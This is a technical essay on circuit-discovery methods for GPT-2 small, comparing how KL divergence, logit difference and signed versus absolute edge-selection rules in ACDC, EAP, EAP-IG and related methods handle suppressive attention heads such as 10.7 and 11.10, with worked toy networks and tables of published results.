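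The KL scores of very weak edges can be too small to compute accurately. With L = 3, a shift of 0.001 gives a KL of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic near 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured such errors in PyTorch, the software library used in most of this research. Among simple families of distributions, more than 85% of computed values near a KL of 10⁻⁷ were wrong by at least 1%, and at smaller divergences about 30% were negative. They report that these errors affect between 19% and 59% of edge scores in GPT-2 circuits. Scores for the strongest edges should be reliable, since large divergences were almost always accurate. But if patching a single edge in the full model gives a tiny negative KL score, the minus sign is a rounding error and does not indicate a suppressor.

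### Components that raise both names

Logit difference does not change when a component shifts both names' logits equally. Suppose that "Mary" has a probability of 0.49, "John" 0.014 and all other tokens together 0.496, and that a head adds 1 to the logit of every name. Corrupting this head lowers both names' logits by 1, which leaves the logit difference the same. But the names' combined probability falls from 50% to 27%, and KL rises to about 0.12. KL would rise by the same amount if a component changed only the logit of "Mary" by 1.

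Whether this omission counts for or against logit difference depends on what the circuit should explain. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use almost the same example and regard the omission as an advantage. In their view, a head that boosts all names is important to the model but does not belong in the IOI circuit, because it does not help choose between the names. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, and say that KL also tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". Someone who wants the circuit to reproduce the model's whole prediction would need to include the head.

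If the corrupted prompt also ends where a name should come next, the head's activation may hardly change, and the head then gets a low score under either metric.

### Why EAP cannot use KL

EAP estimates an edge's effect from the gradient of the metric on the clean prompt. For KL, the gradient with respect to the logit of token i is

∂KL/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

where p is the full model's distribution and q the distribution of the patched model. On the clean prompt with nothing patched, the two are identical, so this difference is zero for every token. The backward pass starts from these zeros and multiplies them by other quantities on the way down, so every edge in the network scores exactly zero.

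Syed and colleagues make the same point without the formula. KL is zero when nothing is patched and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the slope must be zero. EAP keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, but the first nonzero term for KL is quadratic. Using more prompts would not help. Syed and colleagues instead used task metrics such as logit difference.

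### What EAP-IG computes with KL

EAP-IG avoids the zero gradient by taking gradients at blends of the corrupted and clean prompts, where the model's output differs from its clean output. The last of its usual five steps is the clean prompt itself, where the KL gradient is zero, so only the first four steps contribute to a KL score.

The resulting scores differ from exact KL effects in a way that matters for suppressors. In the two-token example, the slope of KL with respect to the logit difference at a blend is

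σ(L′) − p, where σ(L′) is the correct token's probability at that blend

Assume the logit difference rises evenly from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 3 on the clean one. At the five steps it is 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the slopes of the KL divergence with respect to it are −0.307, −0.184, −0.095, −0.036 and 0, which average to −0.124. Corrupting the promoter changes the logit difference by −1 and corrupting the suppressor changes it by +1, so their scores are +0.124 and −0.124. Exact patching in the full model would give +0.031 for the promoter and +0.017 for the suppressor.

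With KL, EAP-IG can give a suppressor a clearly negative score, although the exact effect it is meant to estimate cannot be negative. The model is less confident at the blends than on the clean prompt, so weakening a suppressor moves the model's output towards the clean output. The promoter and suppressor edges get scores of the same size here because the estimate is linear in the shift, whereas the exact effect is roughly quadratic. An absolute rule would rank the two edges equally, while a signed rule would drop the suppressor. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced this use of KL, select edges by absolute score.

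They compared KL with task metrics on six tasks in GPT-2 small, building circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where no smaller one sufficed. They judged every circuit by the task metric, rescaled so that a fully corrupted model scores 0 and the full model 1. KL did well by this standard:

- On IOI, circuits from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. Hanna and colleagues note that this gap appeared only with logit difference and not with KL.
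- On subject-verb agreement, they removed edges that led nowhere from circuits of 1,000 edges. This left 970 edges with EAP-IG and KL, 916 with EAP-IG and the task metric, and 807 with EAP.
- On the word-category task, EAP-IG with KL reached full performance at 2,000 edges, where EAP was only halfway.

For each task, they also picked out the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits all came from true patching or from EAP-IG with KL, and none from EAP-IG with the task metric.

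This is good evidence that KL finds circuits that perform the task, but weaker evidence that it finds the suppressors. A circuit can score higher on the task metric by omitting suppressors, so a high score does not show that it includes them. Hanna and colleagues treated the word-category result with caution for this reason.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) defends KL by arguing that researchers typically judge circuits by their KL divergence from the clean output, so scoring edges with KL directly optimises the final measure. This does not explain the results above, because the final measure there was the task metric. KL is also not the standard choice elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed EAP-GP, write that in practice they always use logit or probability difference. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with KL and define circuit quality using the same two task metrics. In general,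 KL becomes infinite if the patched model's probability for any token rounds down to zero while the full model's does not.

### Restoring a corrupted run

All the calculations so far start from a clean run and corrupt one edge. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, running the corrupted prompt and restoring one clean activation to see how much of the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric. Corrupting tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while restoring tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

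For KL, the result depends strongly on the direction. The table uses the same two-token model, with a clean logit difference of 3 and a corrupted prompt that swaps the names' roles, which makes the corrupted logit difference −3. It shows the change in each metric when only a component of strength 1 is patched.

| Metric | Corrupt promoter (3 → 2) | Corrupt suppressor (3 → 4) | Restore promoter (−3 → −2) | Restore suppressor (−3 → −4) |
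|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Probability of correct token | −0.07 | +0.03 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| KL from clean output | +0.031 | +0.017 | −0.87 | +0.92 |

In the corrupted run, KL starts at about 2.7. Restoring the promoter lowers it, and restoring the suppressor raises it by a similar amount. The change in KL therefore has a sign, and the metric is no longer biased against suppressors.

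Zhang and Nanda tested logit difference, KL divergence and probability in this direction on IOI, averaging over 500 prompts. They restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In their main experiment, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They detected both suppressive heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with logit difference and with KL, but only 10.7 with probability.

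They explain the miss by noting that a probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John", the answer kept a probability of about 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the answer's probability dropped to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads, while logit difference could still detect them.

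KL was not reliable either. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" but not the second, logit difference detected both suppressive heads, while KL and probability detected neither. This happened both with random replacement names and with added noise. They discuss probability's failure but not KL's failure, which one would not expect from the two-token example. On a task about year ranges, however, KL flagged head 10.7 as harmful and the other two metrics did not. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it can detect negative components, and call KL a reasonable alternative.

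They did not test the corrupting direction, which they name as future work. Their argument about probability would change there, because the ceiling at 1 would limit a suppressor's effect. On IOI, the clean probability of the correct name in their data is 0.48, well below that ceiling, and raising the name's logit by 1 would increase it to about 0.72. Researchers who use probability should therefore miss fewer suppressors on IOI when they corrupt a clean run than when they restore a corrupted one. On a task where the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, the suppressor's effect would again be less than half the promoter's, as in the left half of the table.

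Hanna and colleagues cite this work as a reason to avoid probability difference on tasks with a single right answer. They still use it for year ranges, subject-verb agreement and word categories. Each of these tasks has several right answers, and sums of logits over groups of tokens are hard to compare because logits have no fixed scale. GPT-2 small's clean probability difference is 0.81 on year ranges, 0.16 on agreement and 0.21 on word categories, so only year ranges comes close to the maximum.

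## Signed and absolute selection rules in the main algorithms

An algorithm needs a selection rule to turn effect scores into a circuit. ACDC compares each edge's effect with a threshold, while most later methods rank all the edges and keep the highest-ranked ones. If the rule takes sign into account, it can exclude a suppressive edge even when that edge's effect is among the largest in magnitude in the network.

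### ACDC step by step

ACDC starts with the whole network and deletes edges one at a time. Let G be the full graph, H the circuit so far, and F a quantity that should stay low. In the main version of the algorithm, F(H) is the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's, averaged over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. Choose a threshold τ above zero and set H equal to G.
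2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the inputs come last.
3. Take the next node v and go through the edges that enter it. For the edge from w to v, let H_new be H without that edge.
4. If F(H_new) − F(H) < τ, delete the edge, so that H becomes H_new. Otherwise keep it.
5. Continue until no node is left, then return H.

A deleted edge carries its corrupted activation for the rest of the run, so ACDC tests each later edge in a network that is already partly corrupted.

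The test in step 4 is one-sided. ACDC keeps an edge only if deleting it raises F by τ or more, and it deletes the edge if F falls, however large the drop. This seems reasonable when F measures how bad the circuit is, because a circuit can presumably do without an edge whose removal improves it. But with logit difference, the test excludes suppressors. A higher logit difference is better, so ACDC has to minimise its negative, F = −(logit difference), and the change in step 4 becomes the drop in logit difference. If deleting an edge raises the logit difference from 3 to 4, F falls from −3 to −4, and this change of −1 is below every positive τ.

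Lowering the threshold τ towards zero adds weaker promoters to the circuit, but ACDC still deletes every edge that is suppressive when it tests them. A threshold of −1 would keep the edge in this example, but it would also keep every edge that has no effect.

The deletions also spread towards the input. If ACDC deletes a suppressor's last remaining edge towards the output, corrupting the edges into the suppressor no longer changes F, so ACDC deletes them too. The one-sided test can therefore also remove promoting edges, because an edge that inhibits the suppressor is a promoting edge in the full model.

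Small losses can also add up, because each test compares H_new with the current circuit rather than the full model. With τ = 0.5, ACDC would delete ten promoters that each add 0.4 to the logit difference, for a total loss of 4.

### Two alternative conditions

Conmy and colleagues discuss two replacements for the condition in step 4. Both are meant for metrics such as logit difference, on which a circuit can score above or below the model.

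Matching the model: | F(H_new) − F(G) | − | F(H) − F(G) | < τ

Absolute change: | F(H_new) − F(H) | < τ

Under the matching condition, the algorithm deletes an edge if doing so increases the distance between the circuit's metric and the model's by less than τ. A circuit that outperforms the model now counts as worse than one that equals it. For KL divergence, the condition is the same as the original, because F(G) is zero and F is never negative.

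The absolute-change condition depends only on how much the metric changes, not on the model's value. Under this condition, ACDC deletes edges that cause a small change, although Conmy and colleagues summarise it as including only those edges. ACDC therefore keeps both strong promoters and strong suppressors, which makes this an absolute rule in the sense used here.

Conmy and colleagues found matching unstable in practice. When they ran a modified early version of ACDC on IOI, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with a target of 3.55. They attribute the instability to periods when the logit difference is above the target. Removing a promoter then brings the circuit closer to the model, so ACDC discards components that it would have kept if the logit difference had been below the target.

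They also print a general version of the original rule for any metric F, and its sign is the wrong way round. They assume that a smaller F means a better circuit, yet their condition for deletion is

F(H) − F(H_new) < τ

With KL as F, this reverses the rule it is supposed to generalise. It would be correct for a metric that should be high, where F(H) − F(H_new) is the drop in performance, which may explain the error. Anyone who implemented the printed version with a negated logit difference would delete every promoter and keep only the strong suppressors. The algorithm listing has the correct sign.

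### A network with three parts

A toy network shows how far the rules can diverge. Three parts feed the output directly, and their contributions to the logit difference add up:

B = +3, C = +1, N = −1

A deleted part contributes 0. The full model has a logit difference of 3.

With signed logit difference and τ = 0.5, ACDC keeps B and C, because deleting them lowers the logit difference by 3 and 1 respectively. It deletes N, because doing so raises the logit difference. The circuit {B, C} has a logit difference of 4, higher than the model's. With the absolute-change condition and the same threshold, ACDC keeps all three parts, because each deletion changes the metric by at least 1.

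With KL divergence, the outcome depends on the threshold τ and the order of the tests. Deleting only N gives a KL of 0.017 and deleting only C gives 0.031, by the two-token formula from the previous section. Let τ be 0.02.

- If ACDC tests N before C, it deletes N, since 0.017 is below the threshold. The logit difference is now 4. Deleting C as well brings it back to 3, where KL is zero, so KL falls and ACDC deletes C too. The circuit is {B}.
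- If ACDC tests C before N, it keeps C, since 0.031 is above the threshold. It then deletes N, and the circuit is {B, C}.

The order of the tests on B makes no difference here, because deleting B always raises KL by at least 0.15.

| Rule | τ | Order | Circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logit difference | 0.5 | any | {B, C} | 4 |
| Absolute change in logit difference | 0.5 | any | {B, C, N} | 3 |
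| Matching the model's logit difference | 0.5 | any | {B, C, N} | 3 |
| Matching the model's logit difference | 1.1 | N, C, B | {B} | 3 |
| Matching the model's logit difference | 1.1 | N, B, C | empty | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | any | {B, C, N} | 3 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | N before C | {B} | 3 |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | C before N | {B, C} | 4 |
| KL divergence | 0.05 | any | {B} | 3 |

The rows for matching with τ = 1.1 give a small example of the instability. ACDC first deletes N, which leaves the circuit at 4, one above the model. If it tests C next, it deletes C, which brings the circuit back to 3 and matches the model exactly. Deleting B would then increase the distance by 3, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests B before C, deleting B takes the circuit from one above the model to two below it. This increases the distance by only 1, so ACDC deletes B, then deletes C for the same reason,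 leaving an empty circuit.

The circuits {B} and {B, C, N} both match the model's logit difference and have a KL of zero, so neither metric distinguishes them. {B} omits a promoter (C) and a suppressor (N) that cancel. Selecting by KL gives {B} at every threshold from about 0.03 to 0.15, so a KL threshold that is too high can remove a suppressor together with the promoter that offsets it. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would distinguish the two circuits, because removing C lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2 in both the model and {B, C, N} but leaves it at 3 in {B}.

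### The order of testing in GPT-2 small

Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC tests a node's incoming edges as a setting. In their experiments, it runs from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower ones. At the output of GPT-2 small, ACDC therefore tests the edges from the suppressive heads 11.10 and 10.7 before those from the Name Movers 10.0, 9.9 and 9.6. This corresponds to testing N before C in the toy network, where removing a suppressor that falls just under the KL threshold can lead ACDC to remove a promoter too. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results, on the induction task, where a model completes a name by repeating one from earlier in the text.

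The order of testing doesn't affect the results of signed and absolute logit-difference rules in the toy network, but only because the effects of its parts add up. In a real network they often don't. When Wang and colleagues removed either head 10.7 or head 11.10 from their IOI circuit, the effect was small, but removing the other as well had a large effect. Suppose an absolute-change rule with τ = 0.5 tests each of these heads as a whole. It would delete whichever head it tests first, because the change is at most 0.17. It would then keep the other, because deleting that one too would change the logit difference by at least 0.80. The order therefore determines which of the two suppressors stays in the circuit, and in the default order it would be 10.7.

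The signed rule would delete both heads in either order. An absolute rule therefore makes a suppressor more likely to be kept but does not guarantee it, since the rule can still delete a component whose effect is small when it is tested.

### EAP and HISP rank by size

EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so the order of testing does not affect the result. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k, which fixes the size of the circuit in advance, whereas in ACDC the size depends on τ. They also define the exact patching effect, which EAP is meant to approximate, as the absolute change in the metric.

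In the three-part network, the exact scores of B, C and N would be +3, +1 and −1. With k = 2, a signed ranking selects B and C. An absolute ranking selects B but ties C with N, and the circuit's logit difference is 4 if the tie-break selects C or 2 if it selects N. Absolute ranking therefore has a drawback in small circuits, because each suppressor it selects lowers the circuit's performance and takes a place that a promoter could have filled.

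HISP also ranks by size, but it scores components instead of edges. The score of a component C over n prompt pairs is

(1/n) Σᵢ | (C(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ′))ᵀ ∂F/∂C(xᵢ) |

where C(x) is the component's output. Conmy and colleagues normalise the scores within each layer and keep the k components with the highest ones. They report HISP results for KL as well as for task metrics. This is puzzling, because the formula takes the gradient on the clean prompt, as EAP does, and would therefore give every component a KL score of zero.

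### Greedy search and the case for absolute scores

The top k edges need not form connected paths. An edge may have a high score and lead to a head whose own outgoing edges all miss the cut, in which case the edge cannot influence the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore build most of their circuits by greedy search:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
2. List every edge outside the circuit that leads into a node already in it.
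3. Add the edge on this list with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

Every edge in the result leads to the output. However, the search compares only the edges it could add next. If an edge scoring 2.0 enters a head whose only edge to the output scores 0.1, the strong edge does not become a candidate until the search has accepted the weak one. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is likely to exist.

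Greedy search from the output also does not guarantee that the selected nodes are connected to the input. Hanna and colleagues afterwards remove any that are not, since a head with only corrupted inputs contributes nothing. On subject-verb agreement, this step deleted EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely, because EAP had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low and much of the rest of the circuit depended on that edge. Selecting edges by a simple cutoff led to the same problem.

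A signed greedy search would also have a weakness similar to the spreading deletions in ACDC. If it never accepts a suppressor's edge to the output, and the suppressor has no other route into the circuit, nothing upstream of the suppressor ever appears on the list, including promoting edges that work by inhibiting the suppressor.

Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores in both greedy and top-n selection. They acknowledge that choosing the highest signed scores would produce a circuit that performs the task better, but object that it would also discard components that matter because of their negative effect. In IOI, for example, they argue that the heads that lower performance belong in the circuit because these heads account for a significant part of the model's behaviour.

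Their underlying concern is completeness. They argue that many different circuits can perform equally well, but that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique. The toy network supports the first claim, since {B} and {B, C, N} perform identically. Selecting by absolute score is meant to make circuits complete but does not ensure it, and Hanna and colleagues say they could not show that theirs were. Wang and colleagues compared circuit and model under random further deletions, but this takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which deletions to choose. Hanna and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Prakash and colleagues, whose work on entity tracking gave priority to components with a positive effect.

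### One set of scores, two rankings

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses both rules. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which rewards circuits that perform the task well at many sizes, and by absolute score for CMD, which rewards circuits whose performance stays close to the model's. A single set of scores therefore produces two different circuits at each size, one evaluated with CPR and the other with CMD. Participants can also submit finished circuits instead of scores, in which case they choose the selection rule themselves.

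A signed ranking is less strict than ACDC's one-sided test, which deletes a suppressor at any positive threshold. The ranking adds edges from the highest score down until the circuit reaches a set size. The benchmark uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If fewer than half of a model's edges have positive scores, a circuit with 50% of the edges must include some with scores of zero or below. The strongest suppressors are added last, so they are missing from all the small circuits.

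Mueller and colleagues mostly use simple top-n selection. They found that greedy search was necessary for good results only with information flow routes (IFR), a method that scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input. IFR scales the scores so that the edges into each node sum to 1, so a score of 0.3 at one node is not comparable with 0.3 at another. IFR scores also cannot be negative, so signed and absolute ranking select the same circuit. The same is true of methods that learn a mask over the edges, because mask values lie between 0 and 1. With such methods, whether the circuit includes suppressors depends on how the method computes its scores, not on the choice between signed and absolute ranking.

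The benchmark paper's sign convention could also mislead a careful reader. Mueller and colleagues define their metric as y′ − y, where y is the correct answer to the clean prompt and y′ is the correct answer to the corrupted one. Their EAP formula multiplies the clean activation minus the corrupted one by the gradient of this metric. Taken literally, these definitions give promoting edges negative scores, so the signed ranking for CPR would put suppressing edges first. The code evidently does something else, since several of their CPR circuits outperform the full model on average over all circuit sizes.

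### Rules in current use

The newer spectral method in *Beyond Patching* scores attention heads and MLP weight matrices without using corrupted prompts. It averages the gradients over five paraphrases of each prompt, finds the main directions in which these averages vary across prompts, and scores each unit by its share in those directions. The score is the product of two nonnegative factors, so a high score shows that a unit takes part in the task but not whether it helps.

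To compare this method with EAP, *Beyond Patching* converts edge scores into unit scores by summing the absolute scores of all edges attached to a unit. For component u in the earlier toy network, whose two edges score +1 and −1, this sum is 2, while the direct score is 0. The sum finds a component that a direct score would miss, but it also favours units with many edges, since even weak or noisy edge scores add to it.

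*Beyond Patching* warns that EAP-IG with KL may leave out suppressive components because KL carries no information about direction. The lack of direction alone does not cause this, since an unsigned measure can still give a suppressive edge a high score, even though it cannot label the edge as suppressive. Omissions are more likely to occur because suppressors have small effects on KL when the model is confident, or because the gradient estimate is inaccurate.

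Li and Subramani select the top K% of components for each prompt "according to their attribution scores", but do not specify at that point whether the scores are signed or absolute. This matters because their formulas for EAP-IG and RelP have opposite signs. If they had ranked the raw scores, one method would have selected suppressors and the other promoters. They report a weak positive rank correlation between the two methods' component scores, averaging 0.36. One would expect a negative correlation from raw scores, so they probably either took absolute values or made the signs match. The two methods' circuits still have an overlap of only 0.23 for whole heads and MLPs (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit). Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlap more, at 0.56.

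The table below also includes sparse feature circuits, a method from Marks and colleagues that replaces heads and MLPs with thousands of finer units called features. Hanna and colleagues describe its scoring as a variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of input embeddings. Mueller and colleagues count it among the methods that look for any component with a measurable effect, positive or negative.

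In the table, "not stated" means that the description of the scoring and selection steps does not include this information, though the code may.

| Method | Metric | Signed or absolute | Order of averaging over prompts | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | KL; task metrics in variants | signed (one-sided); absolute change in one variant | metric averaged first, then compared | deletes edges one by one below τ |
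| HISP, as adapted by Conmy and colleagues | KL or task metric | absolute | absolute value per prompt, then mean | top k components |
| EAP (Syed and colleagues) | task metric | absolute | unclear | top k edges |
| EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues) | task metric or KL | absolute | not stated | greedy search from the output, then removal of dead ends |
| Sparse feature circuits, as described by Hanna and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues | a loss | absolute | not stated | threshold |
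| MIB baselines (Mueller and colleagues) | logit difference for most methods | signed for CPR, absolute for CMD | not stated | top n; greedy for IFR |
| Bootstrapped EAP-IG (Nikankin and colleagues) | the benchmark's | signed for CPR, absolute for CMD | mean per resample, then mean over resamples | drops edges with unstable scores, then ranks |
| CEAP (Wu and colleagues) | task metric | absolute | mean, then absolute value | top edges |
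| Per-prompt circuits (Li and Subramani) | log-probability of the answer | not stated | selects per prompt, then combines | top K% per prompt, then a minimum share of prompts |
| Spectral method (*Beyond Patching*) | loss based on logit or probability difference | score cannot be negative | averages gradients over paraphrases, then analyses variation across prompts | top K units |

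## What ACDC recovered under each metric

The toy networks show that a selection rule can drop a suppressor, but not how often this happens in a real model. Conmy and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2023. They applied ACDC to tasks whose circuits other researchers had worked out by hand, and measured how much of each circuit it recovered under each metric.

### Heads 10.7 and 11.10

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, a sentence about a trip to the store that ends in "gave a bottle of milk to". To make the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They treated the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues as the correct answer.

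With logit difference as the metric, ACDC found neither of the two Negative Name Movers at any threshold, as one would expect from its one-sided test. With KL divergence, the result depended on the threshold τ:

- At τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads. All nine belong to the hand-made circuit, and none is negative.
- At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges. These include edges between heads 10.7 and 11.10, but also several heads that are not in the hand-made circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

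With KL, ACDC can find the negative heads, but only at a threshold about 14 times lower, where it also returns many other heads. Conmy and colleagues call this "far from optimal" and ask for algorithms that find negative components at higher thresholds. Their two descriptions of the nine-head circuit differ on whether it contains Previous Token heads, but both leave out the negative heads.

The two KL runs differ in their graphs as well as their thresholds. The nine-head run treated each head as a single node, while the 32,923-edge graph splits heads into query, key and value inputs. This probably matters little for the negative heads' direct edges to the output, because those edges are the same in both graphs and ACDC tests them near the start.

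Rounding errors in KL probably did not cause the omission. When Yang and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI, the errors at ordinary 32-bit precision affected scores below about 10⁻⁶, which is thousands of times smaller than either threshold. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same with and without the errors.

### Recovery scored over all edges

To compare metrics across many thresholds, Conmy and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a classification problem. The true-positive rate is the share of the hand-made circuit's edges that ACDC finds. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Each threshold gives one point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that finds every correct edge before any wrong one, and about 0.5 for random selection.

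They ran the same comparison for HISP and for Subnetwork Probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. The table covers IOI, the year-range task, which they call Greater-Than, and the Python docstring task. The task metric is probability difference for Greater-Than and logit difference for the other two.

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | SP, KL | SP, task metric | HISP, KL | HISP, task metric |
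|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

Switching ACDC from KL to the task metric lowers its performance by 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on Greater-Than. The drop probably comes from combining a task metric with ACDC's one-sided test. The task metric alone cannot explain it, because SP does equally well with either metric on Greater-Than, and HISP does slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks. HISP ranks components by absolute score, so it does not penalise suppressors.

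The HISP figures are somewhat suspect, though, because with the task metric they match to three decimal places whether HISP uses corrupted activations or zeros. Its formula should give different scores in the two cases.

ACDC's losses are smaller when Conmy and colleagues count nodes instead of edges. The node-level area is 0.777 on IOI and 0.766 on Greater-Than with the task metric, compared with 0.880 and 0.890 with KL. The edge-level loss therefore has more to do with which connections ACDC keeps between components than with which components it keeps.

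### How an area can fall below 0.5

The paper's best-known result comes from running ACDC on Greater-Than with probability difference. At a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The reference circuit has 262 edges, so this run recovered about a quarter of them with no false positives, even though the area of 0.461 for this task and metric seems to mean that ACDC did worse than chance.

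The low area under the curve may partly reflect how Conmy and colleagues connect the measured points. They assume the worst case, in which the true-positive rate stays at its lower value until the false-positive rate reaches that of the next point. Suppose a method finds 60% of the correct edges at a false-positive rate of 10%, and the next point is the full graph. The area is then at most 0.60, whereas a straight line between the points would give at most 0.78.

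A signed rule loses suppressive edges at every threshold, so its true-positive rate can stall well short of 1. It should lose fewer edges this way with KL, because most deletions move the output further from the full model's.

The area under the curve also depends little on small circuits. In the IOI graph, 31,882 edges lie outside the hand-made circuit, so even if all 443 edges in the low-threshold KL run were wrong, its false-positive rate would be only 1.4%. Every circuit of that size or smaller therefore falls in a narrow strip at the left edge of the plot, and nearly all of the area comes from circuits too large to interpret. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that circuits with more than 10% of the edges supply most of the points on their curves, but they do not expect these circuits to matter much for circuit discovery.

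### The docstring discrepancy

In Conmy and colleagues' table, ACDC scores slightly lower on Docstring with the task metric than with KL, at 0.972 against 0.982 for edges and 0.938 against 0.950 for nodes. However, they write that ACDC works better on Docstring with the task metric. This is true in their experiments with zero activations, where the task metric scores about 0.93 and KL scores 0.906.

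Individual docstring circuits may have shaped their impression. With logit difference and a threshold of 0.067, ACDC found a 98-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.32, fairly close to the full model's 0.48. With KL and a threshold of 0.095, it found a 34-edge circuit with a logit difference of −1.7. Lowering the KL threshold to 0.005 gave a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the full model's. The three circuits differ too much in size to show which metric is better.

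The choice of metric hardly affects recovery on Docstring, unlike on the other two tasks. The IOI results alone therefore don't show that ACDC needs KL on every task.

### Circuits that outperform the model

Conmy and colleagues object to task metrics mainly because ACDC can over-optimise them. The resulting circuit performs the task better than the model and no longer describes the model accurately. On IOI, some small circuits reached a logit difference above 15, which makes the correct name over three million times as probable as the wrong one. The full model's logit difference on their prompts is 4.11, which makes the correct name about 61 times as probable. Circuits with many edges did not reach such high values.

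Missing suppressors can explain only a small part of this. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative heads from their circuit, its logit difference rose by about 1. Most of the excess must come from other edges whose corruption happens to favour the correct name. ACDC tests tens of thousands of edges and accepts every deletion that raises the metric, so many small gains could accumulate.

It is unclear what the reference value of 3.55 for the unstable run measures. Conmy and colleagues attribute it to the IOI circuit, but elsewhere they give that circuit a logit difference of 3.24. The original IOI study reports an almost identical average for the full model, 3.56, so 3.55 is probably the model's value on a broader set of prompts. The run went well above and well below both 3.24 and 3.55.

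Circuits selected by KL can also score above the full model, depending on which activations fill in the missing edges. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI with KL at a threshold of 0.003 and obtained a circuit with 402 edges. They rescaled the logit difference so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the model scores 1. The circuit scored 1.167 when they filled in the missing edges with mean activations, but 0.887 when they used activations from individual corrupted prompts.

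### The absolute-change rule did worse

Conmy and colleagues tested the absolute-change condition, a natural remedy for the lost suppressors, on IOI. Their ROC curves show that it was much less effective than KL and worse even than signed logit difference. They conclude that KL was the "least flawed" metric they tried.

This result is hard to explain if ACDC fails on logit difference simply because it ignores negative effects. If so, the absolute rule should also have removed the stall in the true-positive rate described above. The experiment does not distinguish between several possible explanations.

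One is that the rule adds more wrong edges than right ones. The hand-made circuit contains only two Negative Name Movers, so including suppressive edges adds few true positives. Any other edge that raises the logit difference when deleted counts as a false positive, even if the model uses it.

ACDC measures each change in a partly corrupted network, so after thousands of deletions, an edge that does little in the intact model may have a large effect. A signed rule discards such an edge if the effect is upward, while an absolute rule keeps it. The wide swings in logit difference during the unstable run suggest that such effects are common, although that run used a different condition.

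The redundancy between the two negative heads may also have led the absolute rule to delete one of them.

Conmy and colleagues do not report whether the circuits from the absolute rule contained heads 10.7 and 11.10. The rule could have recovered those two heads, as intended, and still scored badly over the 1,041 reference edges. They make this comparison only for IOI, so it is unknown whether the absolute rule would help on Greater-Than, where the signed rule had the lowest area.

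### EAP with absolute scores

The EAP results make it hard to blame absolute values themselves. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks, using the same kind of hand-made reference. They ranked EAP's edges by absolute score on the task metric and ran ACDC once with that metric and once with KL. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two tasks and the largest average across all three. ACDC with KL had the largest area on the third task.

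Like the absolute-change version of ACDC, EAP ignores the direction of an effect, but it scores every edge in the intact model. This difference suggests that sequential deletion, rather than the absolute value, caused the trouble on IOI. The comparison is not conclusive, because EAP also replaces exact patching with a gradient estimate. A cleaner test would patch each edge in the intact model and rank the edges by their exact absolute effects. Syed and colleagues included such a ranking for Docstring, but considered it too computationally demanding in GPT-2 small.

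They do not report recovery of the negative heads separately, although an absolute ranking should place many of those heads' edges near the top.

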